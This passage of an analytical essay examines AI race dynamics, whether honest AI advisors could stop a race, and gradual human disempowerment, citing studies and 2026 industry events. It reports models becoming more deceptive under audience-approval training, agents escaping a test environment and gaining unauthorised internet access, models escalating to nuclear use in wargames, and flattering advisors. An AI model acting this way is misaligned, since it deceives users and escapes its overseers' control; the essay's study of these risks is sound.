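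Openness between companies looks dangerous in this result only because the teams can do nothing with what they learn except race. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could also build trust, merge or agree to move away from the equilibrium, and they note that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

The model also leaves out alignment research, because each unit of safety always requires giving up one unit of capability. Suppose researchers halve this alignment tax, so that complete safety requires giving up only half a unit. Working through the runner-up's choice again shows that the leader can now choose a safety level of 2Δ/*e*. At an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%, as it did when enmity was halved. Halving both the tax and enmity lowers it to 20%. In this version of the race, reducing the alignment tax and reducing enmity are equally useful,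 and each makes the other more effective.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, teams settle straight into an equilibrium instead of reacting to events, and everyone knows how safe each system is. That last assumption probably makes the model too optimistic, since a team that overestimates its system's safety can take more risk than it means to. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the site LessWrong, a reader proposed adding a government regulator. The same discussion raised the possibility that teams need some kinds of safety just to make a system work in the real world, in which case precautions would put a team at less of a disadvantage. In the model, the race also happens only once, so no team can have a small accident, learn from it and slow down.

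Nobody has measured a company's lead or its enmity in the model's units, so 80% is not a forecast. The model's most useful lesson is that a leader's caution uses up some of its lead. Teams in the model can also reach a high risk of disaster without any mistake or deception, because each knows the risk it has chosen.

### Models trained to win customers and votes

Competition might also erode good behaviour without anyone choosing to give it up. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this by training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to please an audience. The models' tasks were to sell electronic goods, campaign for political candidates and write social media posts about news events. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training, and another 1,024 for testing.

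In the sales task, a model wrote competing pitches for the same product. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, commented on the pitches and picked one. El and Zou trained the model in two ways. In the first, it learned to imitate the pitch most customers preferred and the reasoning that had led to it. In the second, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the customers would say about each pitch. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout. Afterwards, GPT-4o compared each message with its source and flagged harmful content, and human evaluators checked GPT-4o's judgements.

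The table shows the main results for text feedback. Gains are in percentage points above 50%, because a model that did no better than its untrained version would win half of the contests between them. The last two columns show the share of messages with false or misleading content.

| Task | Model | Gain from training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
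| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The trained Llama model made false or misleading claims in about 26 of every 1,000 sales pitches, compared with 23 before training. Some of the falsehoods were small. In one sales pitch, a model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing put the number of dead at 80, when the article had put it at at least 78. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in the election messages and slightly more encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media. They tracked five kinds of harm in two models, and harm rose in nine of the ten cases.

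El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3% gain misrepresented products only 5.7% more often. The election figures also combine results from two different models. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, describe a single system.

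The link between winning and deceiving is also weak. Qwen became more deceptive in sales while selling hardly any more, and Llama attracted more attention on social media while spreading less disinformation. So some of the deception may be a side effect of training that didn't help win over the audience. If so, a seller who noticed it could remove it without giving up profit.

The simulated customers' preferences seem to have been realistic. El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions from Llama before and after text feedback, and they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. But a simulated customer never finds out that the case isn't silicone and never returns it. Real companies face refunds, bad reviews and lawsuits, and a longer experiment that included these might well produce more honest sales pitches. These pressures are weaker for election campaigns,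 which have less to fear from complaints after the vote.

The experiment supports part of Shulman's explanation. The models disobeyed an explicit instruction to be truthful, so they were misaligned with their users in the ordinary one-to-one sense, and the pressure to win came from training on audience preferences. Better alignment methods might have kept them honest. The experiment doesn't test the other part of the explanation, because nobody in it decided how much autonomy to give a system or had to respond to a rival who had decided differently.

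### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its new policy allowed it to continue if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is close to the leader's rule in the race model, where a company can stop only if it is far ahead.

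By September, people in the industry sounded much like the boards in Critch's story. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow by themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it called a "generational leap", three days earlier. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

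Statements like these are easy to make. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, observed that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to work for the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Pauses and cancelled releases require a greater sacrifice, and there were several in 2026 too.

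OpenAI paused parts of its development in the summer, after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because one of them had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

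Competition did not prevent any of this, although OpenAI had no assurance that its rivals would wait. Critch's control loop therefore leaves a company room to lose a few weeks. But OpenAI acted only after its systems had got out, which suggests that it had been giving them too much freedom until then. It also resumed training quickly, on 1 October after 11 days, according to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) from Radar Digital, a minor outlet. Reuters reported that OpenAI had tightened security and barred internet access before restarting, so the September pause did lead to some stricter checks. But OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so a rival that had also paused and waited for the announcement would have lost three more weeks than OpenAI did.

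In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 30 November he announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, though no accident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and would last at least six weeks, or longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called the delay substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six months to a year.

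If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest American rival, it was using up about half of that lead. Some of the time also went into safety work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. The company was training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal, and had fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems.

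Another of Anthropic's new rules restores the kind of check-in that Critch's boards gave up. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, so each model helps build the next. The company now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. These details come from *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. The article also reports that Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, because a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

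Anthropic's restraint was limited, since it continued smaller research projects that Amodei admitted would make up for some of the delay. The research organisation METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as WPXI reported. At that rate, a company that stopped all progress for six weeks of the year would still achieve as much in the other 46 weeks as it would have in about 92 weeks at the old pace. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

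Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but he thinks a "Race to the Top" can work against it by spreading one company's caution to others. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In terms of the race model, precautions would then attract talented staff to a team as well as slowing it down, so each unit of safety would reduce the team's capability by less than one unit.

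Anthropic has the most influence over other companies when it is in front, but being in front speeds up the whole field, as Amodei admits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one to safer practices and one to superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade if even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate. Recruits' conversations can't settle the point, because recruits have a reason to praise their new employer's principles and Amodei has a reason to remember the strategy as working.

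Companies may also slow down out of self-interest. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argued that slowing down suits them because each new model costs more than the last and investors would like to see a profit, UA.News reported. Anthropic's shares, on the market for less than two weeks, rose almost 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise is not strong evidence that investors tolerate caution, because a broker recommended the shares on the same day and the company joined a major stock index.

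OpenAI took the more pessimistic view of competition. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The company wanted industry-wide safety rules because otherwise the more careful companies would lose to those that ignored the risks. According to UA.News, it had asked members of Congress whether competitors could legally agree to slow down together. It asked because the authorities might treat such an agreement as a cartel, an obstacle that Critch's boards also faced.

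By December OpenAI was under more pressure to hurry than in September. Its revenue had stopped growing and was about 20% below target, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in cash.ch's *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*. The main reason was slow demand for its latest model, GPT-6.2, and Anthropic was competing hard for its customers.

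## Whether aligned advisors would stop a race

Shulman's main reason for doubting the Production Web was that somebody would warn the people with the power to stop it. If a government's AI systems are honest with it, he argued in 2021, they will tell its leaders that a war or an unregulated AI industry is about to kill them along with everyone else, and the leaders will act. The argument has six premises:

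1. Advisors are honest. One-to-one alignment works well enough that a leader's own AI does not lie about a coming catastrophe.
2. Their forecasts are accurate.
3. The warnings arrive before people have handed control to machines.
4. Leaders believe them.
5. Leaders would rather survive than win.
6. The powers that matter are few enough to strike a deal and strong enough to enforce it on everyone else.

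Shulman supported the last premise by pointing to the size of the great powers. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, about two fifths of a world economy that he put at more than $130 trillion. He seems to have adjusted only the world figure for differences in local prices, so the true share was probably larger. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These powers, he wrote, regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. They could bear a heavy alignment tax and still stay ahead of anyone smaller. Honest advisors would also help a government detect and put down an attempt by a domestic AI company, or its products, to overthrow it.

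Shulman concluded that reasonably effective one-to-one alignment would remove "a supermajority of the risk". He allowed for two exceptions. AI might let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could block them. The United States and China also "might well wreck the world by knowingly taking gargantuan risks" even with aligned advisors, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

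Critch asked him for a percentage and gave his own estimates. Critch saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom this century, each giving up control of its technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a single power or system taking over the world at about 3% at most. He said both figures had fallen considerably in three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss harm and governments more willing to regulate.

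These odds contradict Shulman less than they appear to, because Critch's 10% includes races between poorly aligned systems, while Shulman was estimating how much risk alignment would remove. If alignment removed two thirds of Critch's 10%, just over 3% would be left, about the same as his estimate for a takeover. A direct comparison would require each man's estimate of the chance of a fatal race between leaders with honest advisors, and neither gave one.

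### Honest advisors who start a war

Jesse Clifton, who researches conflict between AI systems, answered Shulman with a new version of the Flash War, Critch's story of two countries whose AI defences start a war by accident. Clifton's version needs neither a malfunction nor a leader who knowingly takes a huge risk:

- Leaders on both sides hand most military decisions to AI systems, because they mistakenly believe the systems are extremely good at making them.
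- The systems commit their countries to respond to certain threats at once and with overwhelming force. They tell the leaders about these commitments and argue, sincerely, that this is the best strategy and won't end in catastrophe.
- Something triggers the commitments. The fighting moves too fast for the leaders to step in, or they decide that their systems still give them the best chance.
- Neither system can judge how determined the other side is, and they fight until humanity is extinct or beyond recovery.

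Each system in this story has intent alignment. It is simply bad at bargaining and doesn't know it.

Shulman thought the least plausible step was "complete (and irreversible!) delegation to such incompetent systems". He argued that an AI so capable that a country lets it launch nuclear weapons without human direction should not be terrible at forecasting the danger of doing so. He accepted that bargaining could fail and lead to mutual destruction, but thought this shouldn't be very surprising on average, because the AI would have given calibrated forecasts of it. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about one in five of the events it gives a 20% chance happen.

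Clifton was less sure that leaders would notice the incompetence. Leaders might see their systems do well in many other fields and assume the systems were good at this one too, and competition would make leaders reluctant to wait for a thorough test. States have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders could take back control, they might not dare to do so during a war.

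Overconfidence about rare events is also hard to discover from experience. Suppose a system estimates that its government's commitments carry a 1% chance of war each year, when the true figure is 5%. The government would think it was accepting a risk of about 10% over ten years, when the risk was about 40%. Five years of experience would probably not reveal the error, because even at 5% a year there is a 77% chance of no war in that time.

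Clifton added that if leaders do judge their systems correctly, it may be because research on cooperation supplied the simulated conflicts and inspection tools needed to test those systems. Shulman's second premise would then partly depend on work outside one-to-one alignment.

### How good the forecasts are

When Shulman made his argument, AI systems could barely forecast at all. By 2026 they were competing with superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Professional forecasters beat AI systems in all four quarterly contests from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, and their lead grew from 11 to 20 points, according to the review *AI Forecasting in 2026*. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) still projected that its professionals would stay ahead of AI until the middle of 2027. But on 5 September an AI won the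 platform's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

The main comparison with superforecasters comes from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the test takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and the economy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the test. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, said the same of several models in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

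Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing new AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but it is right about the comparison. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that much of the systems' accuracy on market questions comes from the current market price, which ForecastBench gives to forecasters. He calculated that 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions had done worse than that price, and that none had reliably beaten it once he allowed for the number of forecasters tested. Most of the questions a head of state would ask in a crisis have no market price.

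An advisor in Shulman's argument has to answer a question like "If we and our rival both keep racing, how likely is it that everyone will be dead in 15 years, and how much would an agreement reduce that?" This question is conditional, causal, long-term and about AI itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, identifies these as the four kinds of question on which AI forecasters are weak or untested.

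About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its experts thought the systems were still worse than the best humans. For causal questions, the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with an arms race. For long-term questions, researchers would have to wait decades for the answers.

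The best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, despite their success on other subjects. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. Astral Codex Ten counts this forecast among their failures. Some experts regard the errors as a single run of bad luck, since progress in different areas of AI is closely connected. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things have happened, works badly for a technology with so little precedent. An honest advisor with this bias could still warn its government too late.

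Overconfidence is a separate problem. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and mostly did worse than if they had used the base rate. Models have improved since then, but those that score well on average at predicting elections and share prices could still be overconfident in a crisis, which is the fault Clifton gave his military systems.

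### What models do in simulated crises

Forecasting a war accurately doesn't necessarily make a system recommend avoiding it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent accidents and disobedience.

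The table shows the share of each model's games in which it went at least this far.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out war twice, both times through the accident rule after it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini chose all-out war once, deliberately. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose one in any game. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

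Setting a deadline raised the share of games in which GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons from 17% to 100%. It never beat another model without a deadline, but won six out of eight games with one. Its opponents failed to predict this change in behavior. In one game, Gemini forecast a conventional attack on the last turn because GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. Claude, in a single turn, said it might be underestimating the risks of escalation and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike.

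Payne's models played leaders in a game with winners and losers rather than advising anyone, and their mistakes had no real-world consequences. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. Still, the wrong forecasts are a bad sign for Shulman's second premise, because they occurred when a rival under pressure changed its behavior, which is when a leader would most need a warning.

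Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing advice in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight leading models to recommend a course of action to a state in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the state and the wording and asked each model every question five times, collecting 380,560 answers. In crises between states, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these recommendations were to threaten. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, and Claude never recommended it.

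In the arms-control scenarios, GLM advised against cooperating in 72% of answers and Gemini in 69%, while ERNIE favoured cooperation in 59%. The first two figures suggest that AI advisors may not recommend treaties, but they partly reflect the question format, which offered only two options, to cooperate or not. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as a sensible diplomat often would.

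The models' inconsistency is harder to explain away. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. On those questions, a leader could keep asking until the model recommended the kind of option they wanted.

Earlier simulations had also found escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises one with 14 simulated days and 27 possible actions. Every model escalated at first and was prone to arms races, and none reduced tensions during the crisis. All this research tested general-purpose models, usually with a brief description of the situation. A government would presumably give its advisor secret intelligence, instructions and much more time. The results are a reason not to trust today's models in a crisis, but they don't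 show how a superintelligent advisor would behave when the likely outcome was its own principal's death.

### Advice that leaders want to hear

An advisor may give up honesty to please its user, even if it has no intention of taking over. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. El and Zou's experiment, in which training on an audience's approval usually made models more misleading, suggests how this can happen. People prefer agreeable answers and developers train on those preferences, so the system learns to agree.

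A leader can also influence an advisor's answer by how they describe the crisis. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some of their crisis scenarios saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. Three of the eight models then recommended nuclear options more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. This isn't necessarily flattery, since a threat to a state's survival is relevant to its choices. But a president who already believes the worst about a rival will describe the crisis that way, and some advisors will then be more likely to support drastic action.

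Alignment research can reduce flattery, and Shulman would count a flattering advisor as poorly aligned. The fourth premise, that leaders believe what they hear, is less of a technical matter. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that working out how to use accurate forecasts may be harder than producing them. Governments have begun to buy AI forecasts. Mantic, a British start-up, has done work for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. But another company's founder said that hedge funds were usually the quickest buyers, because they can act fast when they see a chance to make money. A fund that ignores a good forecast may also lose money within a week and learn from it, whereas a government that ignores a correct warning about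 extinction would have no chance to learn from the mistake.

Leaders may also believe the warning and keep racing. The US Treasury secretary ruled out a pause because of China, so a reason to expect China to stop would have been more useful than a better forecast of the risk.

### Two leaders and a 20% risk

Suppose two leaders learn from advisors they trust that, if both countries race to build superintelligent AI, there is a 20% chance that everyone will die. If nobody dies, each country is equally likely to win. To find out when they would race anyway, give each outcome a value. Everyone's death is worth 0 to each leader and an agreement under which neither races is worth 1. Losing to the rival is worth 0.5, and winning is worth *W*. If both race, each leader can expect

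0.8 × (0.5 × *W* + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4*W* + 0.2.

This is more than the 1 they would get from the agreement only if *W* is above 2. A leader who values winning at exactly 2 would be equally happy with the agreement or a coin toss between winning and the death of everyone on Earth. Probably few leaders value winning that much, so Shulman's fifth premise seems to hold on this comparison.

Leaders who prefer an agreement may still have reason to cheat on it. Suppose a country that races alone is certain to win if nobody dies, and can take more care, so the risk falls to 10%. Secretly breaking the agreement is then worth 0.9*W*, which exceeds the agreement's value of 1 whenever *W* is above about 1.11. If the rival is already racing alone, staying out is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while joining is worth at least 0.6 to any leader who values winning at least as much as the agreement. So when *W* is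 between 1.11 and 2, both leaders would prefer the agreement to the race, but each would race whatever the other did. The race would still begin even if two honest advisors told them all of this. Advice can make leaders want an agreement, but the sixth premise also requires that they can enforce one.

For example, if *W* is 1.5, a leader expects 1.35 from cheating successfully. If the rival finds out in time and joins the race on equal terms, the leader expects only 0.8. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery is above about 64%. The more a leader wants to win, the stricter inspections must be to deter cheating.

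Leaders may also disagree about the 20%. The table shows how much a leader must value winning, given what he believes, to prefer a race between the two countries over the agreement.

| Believed chance that everyone dies | Believes he has a 50% chance of winning if they survive | Believes he has a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 2.6 |

Suppose both leaders value winning at 1.8, but one believes the risk is only 5%. He prefers the race, so he won't sign the agreement. The other accepts the 20% forecast and prefers the agreement, but once his rival is racing, joining in is worth 0.92 to him and staying out only 0.45. Both therefore race, even though only one doubts the forecast. Convincing one leader, or getting their average estimate right, is not enough to prevent the race.

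Overestimating the chance of winning does about as much harm as underestimating the danger. A leader who accepts the 20% risk but thinks he has a 70% chance of winning will race if he values winning at 1.6, the same as a leader who thinks the odds of winning are even and the risk is 5%. Two rivals can't both have a 70% chance, so if both think they do, accurate advisors would help by telling at least one of them that he is wrong.

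If losing is as bad as death to both leaders, a reliable agreement becomes more attractive, because they need to value winning at 2.5 before they prefer the race. But an unreliable agreement becomes more frightening, because staying out while the rival races is then worth nothing. Unlike the earlier race model, this example keeps the risk fixed once both countries are racing, so it leaves out the extra danger from cutting safety to get ahead. It also assumes that leaders can find terms both will accept, which even well-informed parties sometimes fail to do.

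### Nuclear war or climate change

Shulman expected leaders to respond to a risk of extinction from AI as they do to the risk of nuclear war, which threatens them personally. He contrasted this with climate change, where governments have to accept costs now largely to benefit foreigners and future generations. Another participant in the discussion also compared AI to nuclear weapons, arguing that if the great powers ignored one serious AI accident after another, it would be like their having used nuclear weapons in every war since they first had them. He took the Cold War's many nuclear near misses as a sign that something strongly pushes leaders away from nuclear war. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can count near misses only in a world that has survived them.

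The right comparison depends on whom the race would harm and how soon. If leaders expect an AI to kill them within a few years, they have the same personal reason to stop the race as they have to avoid a nuclear war. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were a modest response of this kind to visible accidents.

If people lose control gradually, the problem is more like climate change. Critch described a business culture devoted only to growth and power that slowly comes to dominate one country, through steps too small to prompt a meeting between that country's leaders and their rivals. By the time the danger is plain, the leaders have little power left to act. An honest advisor could add up the small steps and warn of the trend before people would notice it. But its principal might be a president with four years left in office, and the people who benefited from each step would be lobbying him to ignore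 the warning.

The timing of a risk can affect a leader's decision to race even if his advisor tells him the truth and he believes it. Suppose the 20% risk in the worked example is spread evenly over 40 years, and the leader cares only about the next ten. He then treats it as 5%, and the value of winning needed for him to race falls from 2.0 to 1.6.

An AI race also offers an aggressor more to gain than nuclear war does. Under mutual deterrence, a leader who attacks first can expect retaliation and nothing worth winning. The winner of an AI race might dominate the world, with an 80% chance of surviving to enjoy it if the forecast in the example is right. The two cases would be much more alike if advisors warned of near-certain death, but honest advisors can give that warning only if it is true.

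The sixth premise becomes weaker as powerful AI spreads. Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. But if America's lead over Chinese developers is as short as Amodei says, smaller countries and companies may not be far behind. The great powers would then have little time to turn a shared warning into a rule that everyone else has to follow.

### Building advisors before they are needed

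Shulman wrote about superintelligent advisors, but he also thought the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, among the humans developing AI. Those humans will have to make their decisions with weaker advisors. The third premise therefore fails if they can get good advice about the danger only from the systems that are dangerous to create.

Some researchers want to build the advisors sooner for this reason. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes several kinds of tool in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Some would help people understand a fast-moving situation in time to avoid a disastrous decision. Others would negotiate on behalf of AI companies and countries to find alternatives to racing. Forethought's *Strategic awareness tools* and *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* give more detailed designs.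 One is a secure AI intermediary that would let rivals submit sensitive information, such as evidence that they are complying with a deal, without revealing it to each other. Forethought doesn't claim to have tried these plans with governments.

AI has done fairly well at mediating between ordinary people. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* a system that read the opinions of a small group and drafted a statement its members could support. The British participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, they were discussing questions such as whether to lower the voting age, and they had no armies, no secrets to protect and no reason to lie about what they would accept.

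General-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems built by forecasting companies, according to Astral Codex Ten. As a rough estimate, early specialised work may therefore bring good advice forward by six months, at least on questions that forecasters already answer well. Those months could be valuable just before a dangerous system is built, but they would not make up for the delay if a government took several years to trust the advice.

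In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber sets three conditions for AI advisors that could prevent an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. People must trust the advisors, the advisors must deserve that trust by using reliable methods for finding the truth, and different advisors must be able to trust one another's reasoning. If the explosion would be dangerous, they would advise against it, and people could coordinate around the advice. He imagines two ways this could happen. In one, most of the public hears the same warning and knows that everyone else has heard it, and pressure from a global majority stops the race. In the other, every government gets good strategic advice, including how to verify an agreement, and recognises that its rivals have the same information.

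Goldhaber lists many reasons for doubt. Advisors may flatter their users, and people may be unable to check whether the advice is sound. AI companies have an incentive to train their systems to play down catastrophic risks, and many groups will falsely advertise their systems as truthful. Building trustworthy advisors may take longer than building more capable AI. He also warns against designing the advisors to recommend a particular policy, since people who discovered this would stop trusting them.

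Such advisors could make a race worse, because the skill that helps a leader see the danger can also help him see how to win. One forecasting entrepreneur told Hürriyet Daily News that he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better systems. A government with that fear would try to improve its own advisor and keep it secret, and the secrecy would make the advisor harder for anyone else to trust.

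Goldhaber's third condition is missing from Shulman's list. One-to-one alignment can give an American president an honest advisor, but it gives his Chinese counterpart no reason to believe what that advisor reports about American plans. The two governments could put the same question to a system that both had inspected, but they would need ways to examine how it reasons and an audit procedure that neither side could rig. Critch gave his highest scores to research on these two problems, interpretability and accountability.

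## Whether competition removes human control when each system is aligned

Competition might slowly take control away from people even if every AI system serves its principal well and nobody breaks an agreement. A race between two governments, by contrast, could end in a single disaster that their leaders would try to avoid. Suppose some principals care only about growth, while others also spend resources on people. If that spending makes the second group fall a little further behind every year, they may eventually have no influence at all.

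*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 failure-mode analysis, defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful human influence and any realistic means of restoring it. People can lose control in this sense without dying or being poor. By this definition, people who let machines make most decisions still have control if they can get different results when they want them.

### What it costs to look after people

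Christiano thinks looking after people costs too little for competition to remove them. Competition pushes everyone to reinvest, because those who reinvest more grow faster, but a small difference in saving makes only a small difference in growth. In an example he gave Critch, the average savings rate is 99% and one person saves only 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he wrote, that person's share of the world will have fallen by about half.

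The loss is smaller than that if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate. In an economy that has grown by a factor *G* and saves at an average rate *S*, someone who saves at a rate *s* keeps this fraction of their original share:

*G*^(*s*/*S* − 1).

For Christiano's saver, this is 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69%. The share falls to half only after the economy has grown about 28 million-fold, which would take about 580 years at 3% a year, compared with 310 years for 10,000-fold growth. The correction strengthens Christiano's point, but the result depends heavily on how much the saver spends.

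| Savings rate, in an economy that saves 99% | Share left after 100-fold growth | After 10,000-fold growth | After 100 million-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | 69% | 48% |
| 80% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |

Keeping people alive and comfortable should take a smaller fraction of income as the economy grows. A family that needs 5% of its initial income to live on, and never needs more than that amount, can set aside 5% of its wealth, live on the income from it, and reinvest everything the rest earns. Its share of total wealth never falls below 95% of the original, even against rivals who spend nothing. But the price of what it needs may rise. If farmland prices grow as fast as the economy because the land can also be used for factories, the family has to keep spending 5% of its income and does no better than the 95% saver in the table.

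Christiano added that taxes already transfer much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. Countries with low taxes might gain ground, but he expected that to happen even more slowly, and he expected wars to redistribute far more wealth. He thought competition could most obviously do harm through a race to claim space while property rights are insecure, or through war between blocs that save at different rates.

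Critch agreed that supporting humans takes very few resources in the long run. But he worried that in the early years, organisations that pursued power and ignored human values could quickly overtake the rest. The savings example doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that everyone earns the same return on their investments. If two companies start at the same size, and one doubles every year while the other grows by 50%, the first will be about 18 times as large as the second after ten years. Critch therefore has to explain why organisations that care only about growth would earn a higher return.

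### Copying a rival's strategy

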